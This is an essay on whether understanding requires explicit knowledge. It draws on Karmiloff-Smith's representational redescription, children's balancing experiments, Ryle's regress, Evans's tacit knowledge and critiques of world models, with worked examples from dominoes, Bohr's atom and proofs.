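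Annette Karmiloff-Smith's *Beyond Modularity* (1992) describes four levels of knowledge. At the implicit level, a child can carry out a procedure but cannot take it apart. At the first explicit level, other parts of the child's mind can use the knowledge, so she can compare it with other things she knows and generalize, although she isn't conscious of it. At the second, she is conscious of it and might draw a diagram of it, but she can't put it into words. At the third, she can put it into words, which lets her explain it to other people and connect it with knowledge of quite different subjects.

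Karmiloff-Smith found some of her clearest examples in language. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". James McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recalls her observation that a child who has been using the phrase correctly may start to say "un de mouchoir" when she means "one". This is bad French, but it distinguishes two meanings that the correct phrase does not. Later the child drops the extra word and sounds as she did before. Thomas and Johnson describe similar progress in children's use of articles. Children were mostly right by four or five, later began to stop and correct themselves, and later still could give reasons. One eight-year-old explained that she had said "the book" because there was only one.

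The psychologist Karen Pine and her colleagues turned the theory into a scheme for classifying children on a task with beams. *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model* (Butler, 2007) describes the scheme as follows.

| Level | Evenly weighted beams | Unevenly weighted beams | Child's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Balances them | Balances them | None |
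| Abstraction, nonverbal | Balances them | Fails | None |
| Abstraction, verbal | Balances them | Fails | Mentions weight |
| Third explicit level | Balances them | Balances them | Mentions weight and distance |

The first and last rows have the same scores, so the number of beams a child balances cannot by itself distinguish a four-year-old who works by feel from a nine-year-old who knows why the beam stays up.

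Two further claims set the theory apart from Piaget's. Children go through the process separately for each skill, rather than reaching a given level in everything they know at one age. Karmiloff-Smith also thought that a child has to master a task before her mind starts to redescribe how she does it, whereas Piaget thought that conflict and contradiction push children forward.

### Testing the theory

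Karmiloff-Smith looked for rigid procedures in children's drawings. She asked two groups, aged four to six and eight to ten, to draw a man, a house or an animal that doesn't exist. The younger children changed the size or shape of the parts. The older children also moved parts around or added parts from other things, for example to draw a creature that was half man and half animal. She inferred that the younger children had a fixed routine for drawing a man and could not interrupt it.

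If so, they should have been unable to draw a man with two heads. Karmiloff-Smith asked eight of them to try, and when the first child began a second head, she thought her hypothesis had failed. But then the child gave the second head its own body, arms and legs. All but one of the others did the same.

Spensley tested this interpretation for her doctorate. When she told young children exactly what to change, they could make all the kinds of change that Karmiloff-Smith had seen only in older ones. In another experiment, she timed ten five-year-olds. They took 66 seconds on average to draw an ordinary man, 99 to copy a man with a hat and bow tie, and 100 to copy a man with two heads. The second head took them no longer to copy than the hat and tie, even though a child could simply add a hat and tie to a finished man. Some of the children also planned aloud. One realized that he was about to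 draw a beard and said that he would have to make the head bigger, which would be hard to explain if he couldn't inspect his drawing routine. Karmiloff-Smith accepted Spensley's criticisms of the drawing evidence and thought drawing was an awkward case because the marks on the paper show children where to pick up again.

The results with the blocks were more mixed. Spensley tested 30 children between four and eight years old. The table shows how many of them balanced each of four 17-centimetre blocks.

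| Age | Balances at the middle | 1.9 cm from the middle | 3.6 cm from the middle | 4.2 cm from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Spensley also found the dip, in children a year younger than those in Geneva. But the evidence is weak, because she tested only five four-year-olds, and a wider bar made their task easier. The five-year-olds also tried less hard, and she dropped three of them for giving up. She changed the procedure between age groups too, and admits in a footnote that she should have run the experiment again.

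The pattern within each age group is harder to reconcile with the theory. If four-year-olds work purely by feel, they should find all the blocks about equally easy. But they usually started near the middle, like everyone else, and took longer the further off-centre the balance point was. Many children could balance a slightly uneven block but not a very uneven one, which doesn't fit any of the three phases. Spensley concedes that a vague preference for the middle differs from a firm belief in it, so the theory might still be right.

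Remee, a four-year-old in Spensley's study, kept putting a weighted block on the bar and letting it fall until one clunk sounded softer than usual. He slowed down, tried a point too far towards the heavy end, and then found the right place. But he failed again with the next weighted block, having learned nothing from the first that he could use on it. Spensley also noticed that the surprise changed what he did while he was still failing, although Karmiloff-Smith's theory requires success before such a change.

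Some of Spensley's five-year-olds could say that things balance in the middle and have to be the same on both sides. Karmiloff-Smith's account doesn't require children to be able to put this belief into words at this stage. Spensley suspected that the children had learned it from balance scales at school. If so, they had taken a lesson too literally, and their belief can be explained without an internal process that recodes their earlier skill.

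Butler's own doctoral research is more favourable. He found that children showed the same level of verbal knowledge on two balancing tasks, and that their explanations could improve before their performance did. In lessons on counting, children who had not yet reached the implicit level benefited from practising procedures, while those at or above it benefited from being taught concepts. This is good evidence that the levels are useful, because the lessons could easily have had different results. Sorting children into the levels is much weaker evidence, because a researcher can fit most performances into one of four categories.

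Butler also found that children tended to stay at one level for a while before moving up, and he took this as support for Karmiloff-Smith's account of change. But a child can stay at a level where she fails with every uneven beam, so stability before a change doesn't show that success starts the change.

Other people can help. In *The effect of explaining another's actions on children's implicit theories of balance*, Pine and David Messer tested 140 children aged five to nine, and 104 of them either could not explain balancing or thought that everything balances at its centre. About half of the 104 watched an experimenter balance the beams correctly. The rest watched and also had to explain what they saw, and significantly more of them improved. Putting something into words may therefore help produce understanding as well as reveal it, though having to explain may simply have made the children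 pay more attention.

A child may also know more than she says. Following earlier findings that gestures play a part in learning other things, Pine and Messer (2004), in *More gestures than answers*, studied children's hand movements as well as their words as the children explained balancing. Researchers who counted only spoken explanations would place a child who shows the answer with her hands at too low a level.

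The order of events has held up, but how and why a mind redescribes what it knows is much less clear. Weber, Reuter and Leuchter (2020), in *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children's Reasoning*, still describe children as first trying to balance everything at the middle and later learning that the distribution of weight matters. Thomas and Johnson raise a difficult question for the theory: why do adults never become able to state most of the grammar they have used correctly since childhood?

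### Knowledge in a network and knowledge available to it

The philosopher Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith applied the idea to neural networks in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). One of their examples was a network that McClelland had trained on Siegler's balance-scale problems. Like children, it went by weight at first and took account of distance later, although nobody had given it either rule.

A toy version shows what they thought was missing. Suppose a network adds up two differences between the left side and the right:

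score = 1.0 × (difference in weight) + 0.3 × (difference in distance)

The network answers "left" if the score is positive and "right" if it is negative. For 4 weights on peg 2 against 2 weights on peg 3, the score is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, and "left" is correct. For 3 weights on peg 2 against 2 weights on peg 4, the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the network answers "left", which is wrong. Training might raise the 0.3 to 0.8. The scores would then be 1.2 and −0.6, and both answers would be correct.

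The number 0.8 now encodes that distance matters a good deal, and it affects every answer the network gives. But no part of the network takes that number as an input. The network can't compare it with the 1.0, detect that adding is the wrong operation, or use it to work out where to hang another weight. The training algorithm reads and changes the number, but only from outside and only to reduce errors. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the knowledge is in the system but is not available to it. They wrote that networks of the time stopped at this kind of learning, which is where human redescription begins.

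They did not rule out networks that could do more. Doing so would have been odd, since brains are networks too. In *Learning & Labeling*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993) welcomed their paper for making clear that researchers needed a model of a mind that enriches itself by "re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented".

After McClelland presented the balance-scale network at a conference in Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but not with redescription, which mattered more to her. Writing more than 30 years later, he agrees that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He also thinks that people gain some strategic control over their thinking, and that a theory has to explain how.

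He answers that networks can be built to do part of this, and describes work with his former student Andrew Lampinen. While an ordinary network answers a question, its connection weights stay the same and only the activity of its units varies. Lampinen made one network's weights depend on a pattern of activity, which a second network translated into weights. Networks are good at turning one pattern into another, so a third could learn to alter this pattern and so change what the first network did.

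In experiments with games, the system learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. After practising on some games, it could do the same for others. This is a modest version of a person's ability to lose at noughts and crosses on purpose, without learning a new game, once they know how to win. Lampinen also set the pattern directly with sentences, so that a description in words determined how the network behaved.

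Lampinen's system goes beyond the toy network because it can operate on something that stands for its own strategy. But it starts with the pattern and produces the weights, which is the reverse of redescription, where Karmiloff-Smith's children start with a skill and work out what it contains. A system that could extract such a pattern from the weights of a network trained in the ordinary way would be closer to what she had in mind.

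McClelland points to a different gap, which is that Karmiloff-Smith thought learners actively redescribe their knowledge on their own initiative, while Lampinen did the redescribing himself in these experiments. McClelland was writing before researchers began to test whether large language models can describe what they have learned. Children may also fall short of his standard. Those in Pine and Messer's experiment learned more about balancing when an adult asked them to explain it, and it is unclear how many would have tried to explain it unprompted.

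## Does understanding require an explicit model?

A nine-year-old who can explain why a lopsided block tips knows something that a four-year-old who balances it by feel does not. Philosophers disagree about whether the four-year-old understands balancing less well or not at all.

Alison Hills takes the stricter side in *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose a block has metal hidden in its right-hand end and therefore balances to the right of its middle. On Hills's account, someone who understands why it balances there believes the correct explanation and, in suitable circumstances, can:

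1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the position of the metal that the block will balance to the right of its middle;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a block with metal in its left-hand end;
5. give the right explanation when she is told where the first block balances;
6. give the right explanation in the similar case.

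The list excludes people who have only taken someone's word for something. Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who believes eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend told her so. Eleanor may know it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. If somebody asks her whether wearing leather shoes is also wrong, she has to ask her friend again. The list also excludes the four-year-old, who can balance a block but can't explain how.

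Every item on the list is an ability, and Hills compares understanding why to knowing how to do something. So an ability theorist can require explicitness too. It's less obvious why explaining should be one of the required abilities. In ethics there is a good reason, because people owe one another justifications, and someone who does the right thing but can't say why can't give one. That reason doesn't apply to balancing blocks, where items 3 and 4 seem to matter more. A child could show something close to those two abilities without speaking, by placing each new block correctly as soon as she felt which end was heavier.

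### Knowledge that explains

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general argument for valuing explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle, a machine that predicts the outcome of any experiment but never explains anything. Engineers could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that it would explode on take-off, but they would have to work out for themselves what was wrong with the design.

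They could also keep submitting altered designs until one worked. But if the ship has 100 parts with ten options for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ designs to try, and engineers who don't know why the first one exploded don't know where to start.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch contrasts the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad with the modern explanation of the seasons, that the Earth's axis is tilted. The tilt implies that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter. A Greek farmer with no theory might know by habit exactly when to sow, but he would sow at the wrong time if he moved to Australia. Deutsch also counts the information in genes as knowledge, such as a bird's knowledge of how to build a nest, but he says that such knowledge is never explanatory. He considers it different in kind from an astronomer's knowledge.

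Deutsch's division does not quite match the one between explicit and inexplicit knowledge. He points out that a modern mathematician who saw Roman numerals for the first time might already understand them without realizing it, because her general ideas about numbers cover them. He also thinks that people learn from one another by guessing at the point of what others do, whereas apes copy the movements, and that much of what people learn this way is never put into words. So he supports the claim that understanding needs explanations, but not the claim that the person must have stated them. Stating them is still useful, because other people can then find the mistakes.

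### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that people can act intelligently without first considering a rule about how to act. Unlike his colleagues, he thought that skill comes before rules. He repeated the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

Ryle argues that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first. Suppose a chess player could make an intelligent move only after consulting a rule, such as "castle early". People can consult rules badly, as when a weak player thinks of castling while her queen is under attack. To consult the rule intelligently, she would first have to consult a second rule about which rules suit which positions. She could misuse that one too, so she would need a third, and so on, and she would never move a piece. Ryle compares this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody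 had any money to begin with.

A person can also have the right rule in mind and fail to act on it. Ryle imagines a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that skill also came from instructions, she would need another manual to follow the first.

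Ryle makes the same point about reasoning, using a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal, but doesn't see that copper must conduct electricity. The teacher adds that if the first two statements are true, then copper conducts electricity. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. The teacher can keep adding statements forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

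The regress is a good argument against the idea that all intelligent action requires consulting rules. It does little to weaken Hills's view, because she can say that the ability to explain is a skill and that nobody needs a further explanation to use it. She can also agree that a chess player may be brilliant without being able to explain a single move, and add that this player doesn't understand why the moves are good.

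Ryle also rejected the reply that a skilled player knows the maxims "implicitly", because a fool could have the same implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. If that were right, it would count against inexplicit models as well as explicit ones. But a model doesn't need an intelligent user if a mechanism uses it. Kelvin's tide predictor adds the Moon's pull to the Sun's because of the way its pulleys are connected, without needing a rule about when to add. An inexplicit model in a brain could work the same way.

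### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Philosophers still disagree about how to reconstruct the regress, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress needs two premises and that no single reading makes both true. Noë sets out their argument and then criticizes it in *Against intellectualism* (2005).

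The first premise is that whenever someone does something, she uses knowledge of how to do it. Stanley and Williamson restrict this premise to intentional actions, because people do some things without knowing how to do them. Hannah digests food without knowing how to digest it, and she could win a fair lottery without knowing how to win one.

The second premise is that a person must contemplate a fact before using her knowledge of it. If contemplating is an intentional action, this is false, because someone who walks through a doorway uses her knowledge that there is a door there without saying so to herself. Ryle's defenders could answer that she contemplates the fact automatically. But then contemplating is more like digesting than like an intentional action, so the first premise no longer covers it and the regress stops.

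Noë objects that digestion isn't something Hannah does, because her digestive system does it for her. He adds that a person might contemplate a fact unconsciously and still be acting. That is possible, but defenders of the regress have to show that every use of knowledge includes such an act, and Noë doesn't defend Ryle's version of the argument. He prefers a regress about concepts. To grasp a fact about red things, a person needs the concept of red, and she can't have acquired every concept by grasping further facts. At some point she must simply be able to tell red things from others.

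In Stanley and Williamson's theory, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact: that a certain way of riding is a way to do it. The rider has to think of this way practically, as something for her to do. She can use what she knows without bringing it to mind, and she may be unable to describe it except by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this". So although the theory treats skill as knowledge of facts, it doesn't support the view that understanding must be explicit.

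Other cases in this debate separate explaining from doing. Stanley and Williamson describe a ski instructor who knows how to perform jumps that she can't do herself. Noë replies that she may only know how people do the jumps, unless she used to do them. Either way, she could explain a good landing in detail to a pupil who lands much better than she does.

### Competence before comprehension

Daniel Dennett argued for much of his career that comprehension is a late product of competence. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he uses lifts as an example. Human operators once ran them by following a book of rules, such as not opening the doors between floors. Engineers later built automatic controllers that follow much the same rules. The controllers also keep the doors shut between floors, though unlike the operators they don't understand why. Evolution produced competent animals without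 any engineer who understood the design.

Dennett thought comprehension consists of further competences, added by degrees. Some animals repeat whatever has been rewarded. Others can first try out actions in their heads, much as Craik proposed, and so avoid those that would kill them. Humans also have thinking tools, such as words, maps and arithmetic, which they can use to examine their own methods. On this view, a person who can explain her skill has more competences than one who can't, but no extra ingredient that turns competence into comprehension.

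Dennett's view fits Hills's list fairly well, since all six items on it are competences. They disagree about where understanding begins. Dennett would see no sharp beginning, while Hills requires most of the list. The fact that understanding can develop gradually doesn't settle who is right. People grow up gradually too, but there are still children and adults, and a voting law has to set an age.

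Freeborn argues that a young child who can sort pets she has never seen before into cats and dogs plausibly understands something about what makes an animal a cat, even if she can't say what it is. Hills could accept the facts about this child, but in Hills's sense the child doesn't understand why one animal is a cat and another isn't, because the child can't explain it. Freeborn claims only that the child understands a property, and his definition deliberately leaves out causes.

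### A hundred sentences or twenty words

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans showed how to tell whether a speaker who can't state what she knows has a model or a long list. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) works through Evans's example, a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. For example, the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

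A theorist can describe what a speaker of this language knows in two ways. The first is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The second has 21 statements: one for each of the ten names, one for each of the ten predicates, and a rule for combining them. Both give the same meaning for every sentence, so no vocabulary test can show which of them fits a given speaker.

Evans's answer was to look at how speakers learn and forget. Suppose one speaker has stored whole sentences and another has stored words.

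| | Stored sentences | Stored words and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learns ten sentences that use each word once | Understands 10 | Understands 100 |
| Forgets one stored item | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 |
| Forgets two stored items | Loses 2 | Loses 19 or 20 |

The speaker loses 19 sentences if she forgets a name and a predicate, because one sentence contains both. If a speaker who had stored whole sentences forgot ten at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about one in 866 billion, though she might happen to forget exactly the ten that contain John's name. We can check which sentences a speaker has lost without asking her anything about grammar.

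Patterns of forgetting can mislead, though. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells an example by the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a speaker stores all 100 sentences separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient feed the grid, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses sentences in the same pattern as someone who has forgotten a word. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells contain. Davies therefore added a test of how a speaker revises what she knows. If she found out that *F* in *Fa* means "is bearded", the speaker with the grid would change only that sentence's cell, while a speaker who had stored words would change her reading of all ten sentences containing *F*, including *Fb*.

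How speakers revise their understanding can reveal even finer differences between them. A speaker might have no general rule for combining words, and instead know separately how each of ten predicates combines with a name. If she then learned that every sentence in the language was about the past, so that *Fa* meant "John was bald", she would have to correct each predicate separately, whereas a speaker with one general rule could reinterpret all 100 sentences by correcting that rule.

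*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a version of the nutrient story couldn't also explain revision. Perhaps one could, but something in the brain would have to carry the new meaning of *F* to exactly the ten cells that need it. A brain that did this reliably would seem to have a separate representation of *F*.

Wright also objects that nothing in Evans's speaker corresponds to the rule for combining words. Evans says that the speaker who stores words has 20 brain states that explain her behaviour, one for each word, but the description has 21 statements, one for each word and one for the rule. No state corresponds to the rule because Evans defines knowing a name as being disposed to understand it in combination with any predicate one knows. Wright then asks why anyone should describe the 20 states as knowledge about meanings, since a theorist could keep the list of 100 sentences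 and add that a single brain state is involved in all ten that contain *a*. This is a fair objection to Evans's theory of meaning. It matters less for deciding whether the speaker has a model or a list, because a theorist who added 20 such facts to the list would in effect have described a model.

### The rat and the poison

Evans called the 20 states "tacit knowledge" but denied that they were beliefs. As Wright explains it, his reasoning starts with a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. The rat's state differs from a belief that the food is poisonous because the rat can only avoid the food. A person with that belief can use it in many ways, depending on what else she believes and wants. She can keep the food away from her family or serve it to them, take a little more every day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to be too ill for an appointment.

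A speaker's tacit knowledge that *a* stands for John resembles the rat's state. She uses it to work out what sentences mean, and Evans says that it is "not even potentially at the service of any other project". But once she has worked out that *Fa* means John is bald, she can use that as she likes, whether she repeats it, denies it, or keeps quiet to spare John's feelings. Wright mentions John Campbell's objection that knowing the plot of *Bleak House* doesn't serve many projects either. Wright replies that how people use that knowledge still depends on what they want. Someone who knows the ending could spoil it for an enemy and keep it from a friend.

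*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that a state so cut off from a person's reasons isn't knowledge of any kind. Whether or not it is knowledge, Evans's test is different from asking whether a person can state what she knows. Wright imagines a cleverer rat, which moves the poison to a rival's feeding place, keeps its young away from the poison and slips some into the experimenter's tea. He thinks this would give us some reason to credit the rat with real beliefs, although it couldn't tell anyone what it was doing. Ryle's stupid chess player, by contrast, can state every maxim but can't use any of them.

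Ryle had a similar test for knowledge of facts. Suppose a man can recite that Henley is 23 miles from Oxford. Someone tells him that Nettlebed, on the road between them, is five miles from Henley, but he can't work out that it is 18 miles from Oxford. Ryle says the man has the fact the way a museum has an exhibit, when he should have it the way a workshop has a tool.

### A condition, a degree or a separate achievement

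Understanding can't always require an explicit model, because people understand their native languages without being able to state all the rules. A speaker of Evans's language who hears *Fa* and takes it to mean that John is bald has understood the sentence, even if she can't state a single rule of grammar. She may not understand the grammar itself. A linguist might be able to state all 21 rules of the language but need a minute with a pencil to work out what a sentence means. Hills and Freeborn would disagree somewhat less if they specified what the person is supposed to understand. Hills's requirement is reasonable for understanding why something is so, though a person who can't speak but can draw the cause or point to it should also count as understanding.

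People who can explain a skill can't always do everything that people with only the skill can do, so explicit understanding isn't simply a higher degree of the inexplicit kind. Karmiloff-Smith's six-year-olds had a rule about balancing and did worse with the weighted blocks than children who worked by feel. The ski instructor may never have been able to jump as well as her pupils.

Inexplicit understanding can also be better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* (2012) quotes Ryle's remark that people use their knowledge of how to tie a clove hitch when they correct mistakes, imagine tying it, teach pupils, and infer from a bad knot what went wrong. A sailor who could do all this except teach would have few words for what he knew, but he could use it in many ways. Ryle's circus seal has only been drilled to perform its trick. Neither can state a rule, but the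 sailor plainly understands more.

So not being able to state something reveals very little about how well a person or a machine understands it. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) grants neural networks a thin kind of know-how in the domain they were trained on, but argues that a system doesn't have tacit knowledge just because nobody can see how it works.

Explicitness therefore seems to be separate from understanding, though it is valuable because it usually makes knowledge useful for more purposes. A lifelong speaker of Evans's language who read a grammar of it for the first time would understand *Fa* no better than before. But she could now teach the language from ten well-chosen sentences, compare it with others, and notice that it has no way of saying that John is not bald.

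## Is an accurate model enough for understanding?

A person could have a model that is accurate in every detail, reason from it without mistakes, and still not understand what she is modelling. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue this in *Beyond World Models*, against a common view in AI research that a world model is a large part of understanding. A world model, in their sense, is an internal representation that tracks objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. They use cases about a computer made of dominoes, mathematical proofs and a theory of the atom to argue that tracking states and changes isn't the same as understanding. They don't claim that machines are incapable of understanding.

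### Why is that domino still standing?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the domino computer in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along chains of dominoes, split, merge and go round in loops. With the right layout, the network can test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an "input stretch" and tips the first. A signal later runs down a "divisor stretch" if the network finds a divisor other than 1 and 641, or down a "prime stretch" if it finds none.

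With 641 as the input, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. According to a model that tracks every domino, a given one stays up because its neighbour never fell. That neighbour stayed up because its own neighbour did, and so on, so the full explanation is that no chain of falls starting from the first domino reaches this one. That is true, but a much better explanation is that 641 is prime.

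An accurate simulation of the dominoes can predict what this machine will do without the better explanation. It would show the divisor stretch falling for 642 and staying up for 643. But someone who knows what the machine is for can get the same answers with far less work. She sees at once that 642 is even. For 643 she needs only nine short divisions, by the primes from 2 to 23, because any number below 26² = 676 that isn't prime has a prime factor below 26. She can also predict the output of a prime-testing machine made of water pipes, which the domino simulation doesn't cover. And she can recognize a fault. If the builder misplaces a domino and the divisor stretch falls for 641, an accurate simulation of that layout will predict the fall, but only someone who knows that 641 is prime can tell that the result is wrong.

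One reply is that a richer model would include what is missing. Here, the states of such a model would be the number under test, the divisor the machine is currently trying, and whether it has found one that works. Its rule would be to try the next divisor until none are left. This is still a model of states and changes, but it tracks three things instead of thousands. A person who had this model, and knew which loop of dominoes tests for which divisor, could give both Hofstadter's explanation and the domino-by-domino one.

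David Deutsch, who values explanations above predictions, accepts Hofstadter's argument in *Going loopy over consciousness*, his 2007 review of the book for Physics World. He calls it arbitrary to treat explanations in terms of tiny parts as more fundamental than others. He notes that Hofstadter eventually backs away from the argument because physical law alone determines what material things do. Deutsch replies that physical laws don't push anything either, since they too are predictions and explanations.

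### Picturing Bohr's atom

In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can circle the nucleus only in certain fixed orbits. When an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one, the atom gives off light whose frequency depends on the difference in energy between the two orbits. In hydrogen, the energy of orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second therefore releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts as red light, and a jump from the fourth to the second releases 2.55 electronvolts as blue-green light.

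Bohr restricted the orbits because glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain sharp frequencies, which appear as separate lines when the light passes through a prism. Classical physics predicted a continuous band. The philosopher Karl Popper held that to understand a theory, a person must know the problem it was meant to solve and why existing theories had failed. Gupta and Pruthi use his example of someone who learns Bohr's theory without hearing about the spectral lines. She can picture electrons jumping between orbits, but the rule that confines them to those orbits will seem arbitrary to her.

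This seems to be the weakest of their cases, because it changes what the student is supposed to understand. If her model includes the light as well as the orbits, she can calculate the lines from it, whether or not anyone has told her that Bohr was trying to explain them. She lacks knowledge about Bohr's theory and its rivals, but that is knowledge of a scientific debate rather than of the atom. Conversely, a historian can understand Bohr's theory extremely well while knowing that its picture of the atom is wrong, since physicists have given up his orbits.

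A richer model could include the debate. Adding only the fact that Bohr wanted to explain spectral lines would help very little, since a student can memorize that too. It would help more if she could work out what each theory implies. For example, she should be able to infer that if electrons could orbit the nucleus at any distance, their jumps could be of any size, and the separate lines would merge into a band.

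### Checking a proof

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré observed in 1908 that some people feel they have understood a proof once they have checked that every step is correct. Most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi apply this to world models by treating a proof as a series of states. Each state contains what the proof has established so far, and the rules of logic govern the changes between states. Such a model can confirm that every step is valid, but the order of the steps will seem arbitrary.

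One of their examples is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so some prime is not on the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is a new prime. The six primes up to 13 give 30,031, which is the product of two new primes, 59 and 509.

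A reader can check all this without knowing why anyone would think to multiply the primes and add 1. The reason is that every prime on the list divides the product, so none of them divides a number that differs from the product by 1. A reader who sees this also sees that subtracting 1 would work for this list (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 29) and that adding 2 would not, because 32 is divisible by 2.

Don Zagier's proof from 1990 is a more extreme example. It shows in one sentence that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. It uses all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime, and two ways of changing one triple into another. One swaps y and z. The other is a rule with three cases. For instance, if x is less than y − z, it replaces (x, y, z) with (x + 2z, z, y − x − z). For the prime 13, there are just three triples.

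| Triple | Zagier's rule gives | Swapping y and z gives |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | The same triple | (1, 3, 1) |
| (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| (3, 1, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | The same triple |

Doing either operation twice returns the original triple, so each operation sorts the triples it changes into pairs. Because Zagier's rule leaves exactly one triple unchanged, the total number of triples is odd. An odd number of triples can't all pair off, so swapping y and z must also leave at least one unchanged. In that triple y equals z, and the prime is therefore x² + 4y², or x² + (2y)². For 13 this gives 3² + 2².

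Checking the rule takes only some school algebra, but the rule seems arbitrary. According to an online discussion that Gupta and Pruthi cite, many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it. A picture supplies much of the missing explanation. It shows a square with sides of length x and four y-by-z rectangles around it like the sails of a windmill, with a total area equal to the prime. There is usually one other way to cut the same outline into a square and four rectangles, and Zagier's rule switches between the two. For example, a 3-by-3 square with four single cells attached has the same outline as a single cell surrounded by four 3-by-1 strips.

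In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) give a general account of the plan behind a proof, which a line-by-line checker lacks. They describe a plan as a tree of aims. The top aim is to prove the theorem. It splits into smaller aims, which split again until a single inference can meet each one. To prove that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, a mathematician might decide to deal with even and odd numbers separately and then combine the results. Combining them is the last line of the written proof, but it is part of the first decision in the plan. Similarly, someone planning a trip by plane may choose the bus to the airport last, even though she will take it before the flight.

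On this account, a reader understands a proof if she can reconstruct the tree and reproduce, by her own reasoning, the decisions that led from each aim to the smaller ones. A richer model could contain the tree, but that would not be enough for understanding, because a student could memorize the tree for Euclid's proof as easily as the proof itself. She would then be no better off than Ryle's stupid chess player with his maxims.

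### Can a richer model explain anything?

Gupta and Pruthi expect the objection that they chose the wrong states. They answer that if states can include mathematical properties, strategies, history and motives, defenders can explain away any failure by adding another state, so no evidence could count against their view. They also call the objection circular, because the states it adds already include the understanding they are supposed to explain.

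They are right that it is hard to imagine what could refute the general claim that some model or other would capture any given case of understanding. But claims about particular models can be refuted. If a student has the three-part model of the domino computer, she can predict the result for 643 without following any dominoes. If she can't, the claim that she has that model is false. For this to work, the defender has to say before the test what the model contains.

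Choosing abstract states is not obviously cheating, either. Gupta and Pruthi themselves point out that a world model of a board game tracks what is on each square and ignores the grain of the wood. Researchers track squares because the rules of the game are about squares, and they have an equally good reason to track numbers in a machine built to test numbers. Gupta and Pruthi also decline to define understanding, because experts disagree about it. That is reasonable, but it makes their own position hard to refute as well, since a critic can always name something else that a model leaves out.

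The charge of circularity is stronger. The model of every domino and the three-part model are both accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one explains why the divisor stretch is still standing. An account of understanding also has to address which facts matter for which question. Freeborn's account partly does this, because it ties understanding to a particular property and requires only a model adequate to the purpose.

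### Eleven signs of understanding a proof

In 2008, the logician Jeremy Avigad drew up a fairly concrete but open-ended list of eleven things a person who understands a proof should be able to do. Hamami and Morris sort these abilities by whether they concern the plan of a proof, checking it, or general mathematical skill. The table applies each ability to Euclid's proof.

| Ability | In the case of Euclid's proof | Type |
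|---|---|---|
| Answer a sceptic and fill in details | Show that every number above 1 has a prime divisor | Checking |
| Give an outline | Make a number that no prime on the list divides | Plan |
| Put it in different terms | Restate it as a proof by contradiction | Skill |
| Separate key steps from routine ones | Pick out the step of adding 1 | Plan |
| Explain why the steps are natural | Say why it helps to multiply the primes first | Plan |
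| Give examples | 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 | Skill |
| Say where the assumptions are needed | Point out that the list must be finite to have a product | Plan |
| Relate it to another proof | Compare it with the proof that there is no largest number | Plan |
| Generalize it, or weaken it | Adapt it to primes that are one less than a multiple of 4 | Checking |
| Calculate something the theorem promises | Get the new primes 3 and 5 from 2 and 7, since 2 × 7 + 1 = 15 | Skill |
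| Draw a diagram | Mark the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 on a line and show that 31 is not among them | Skill |

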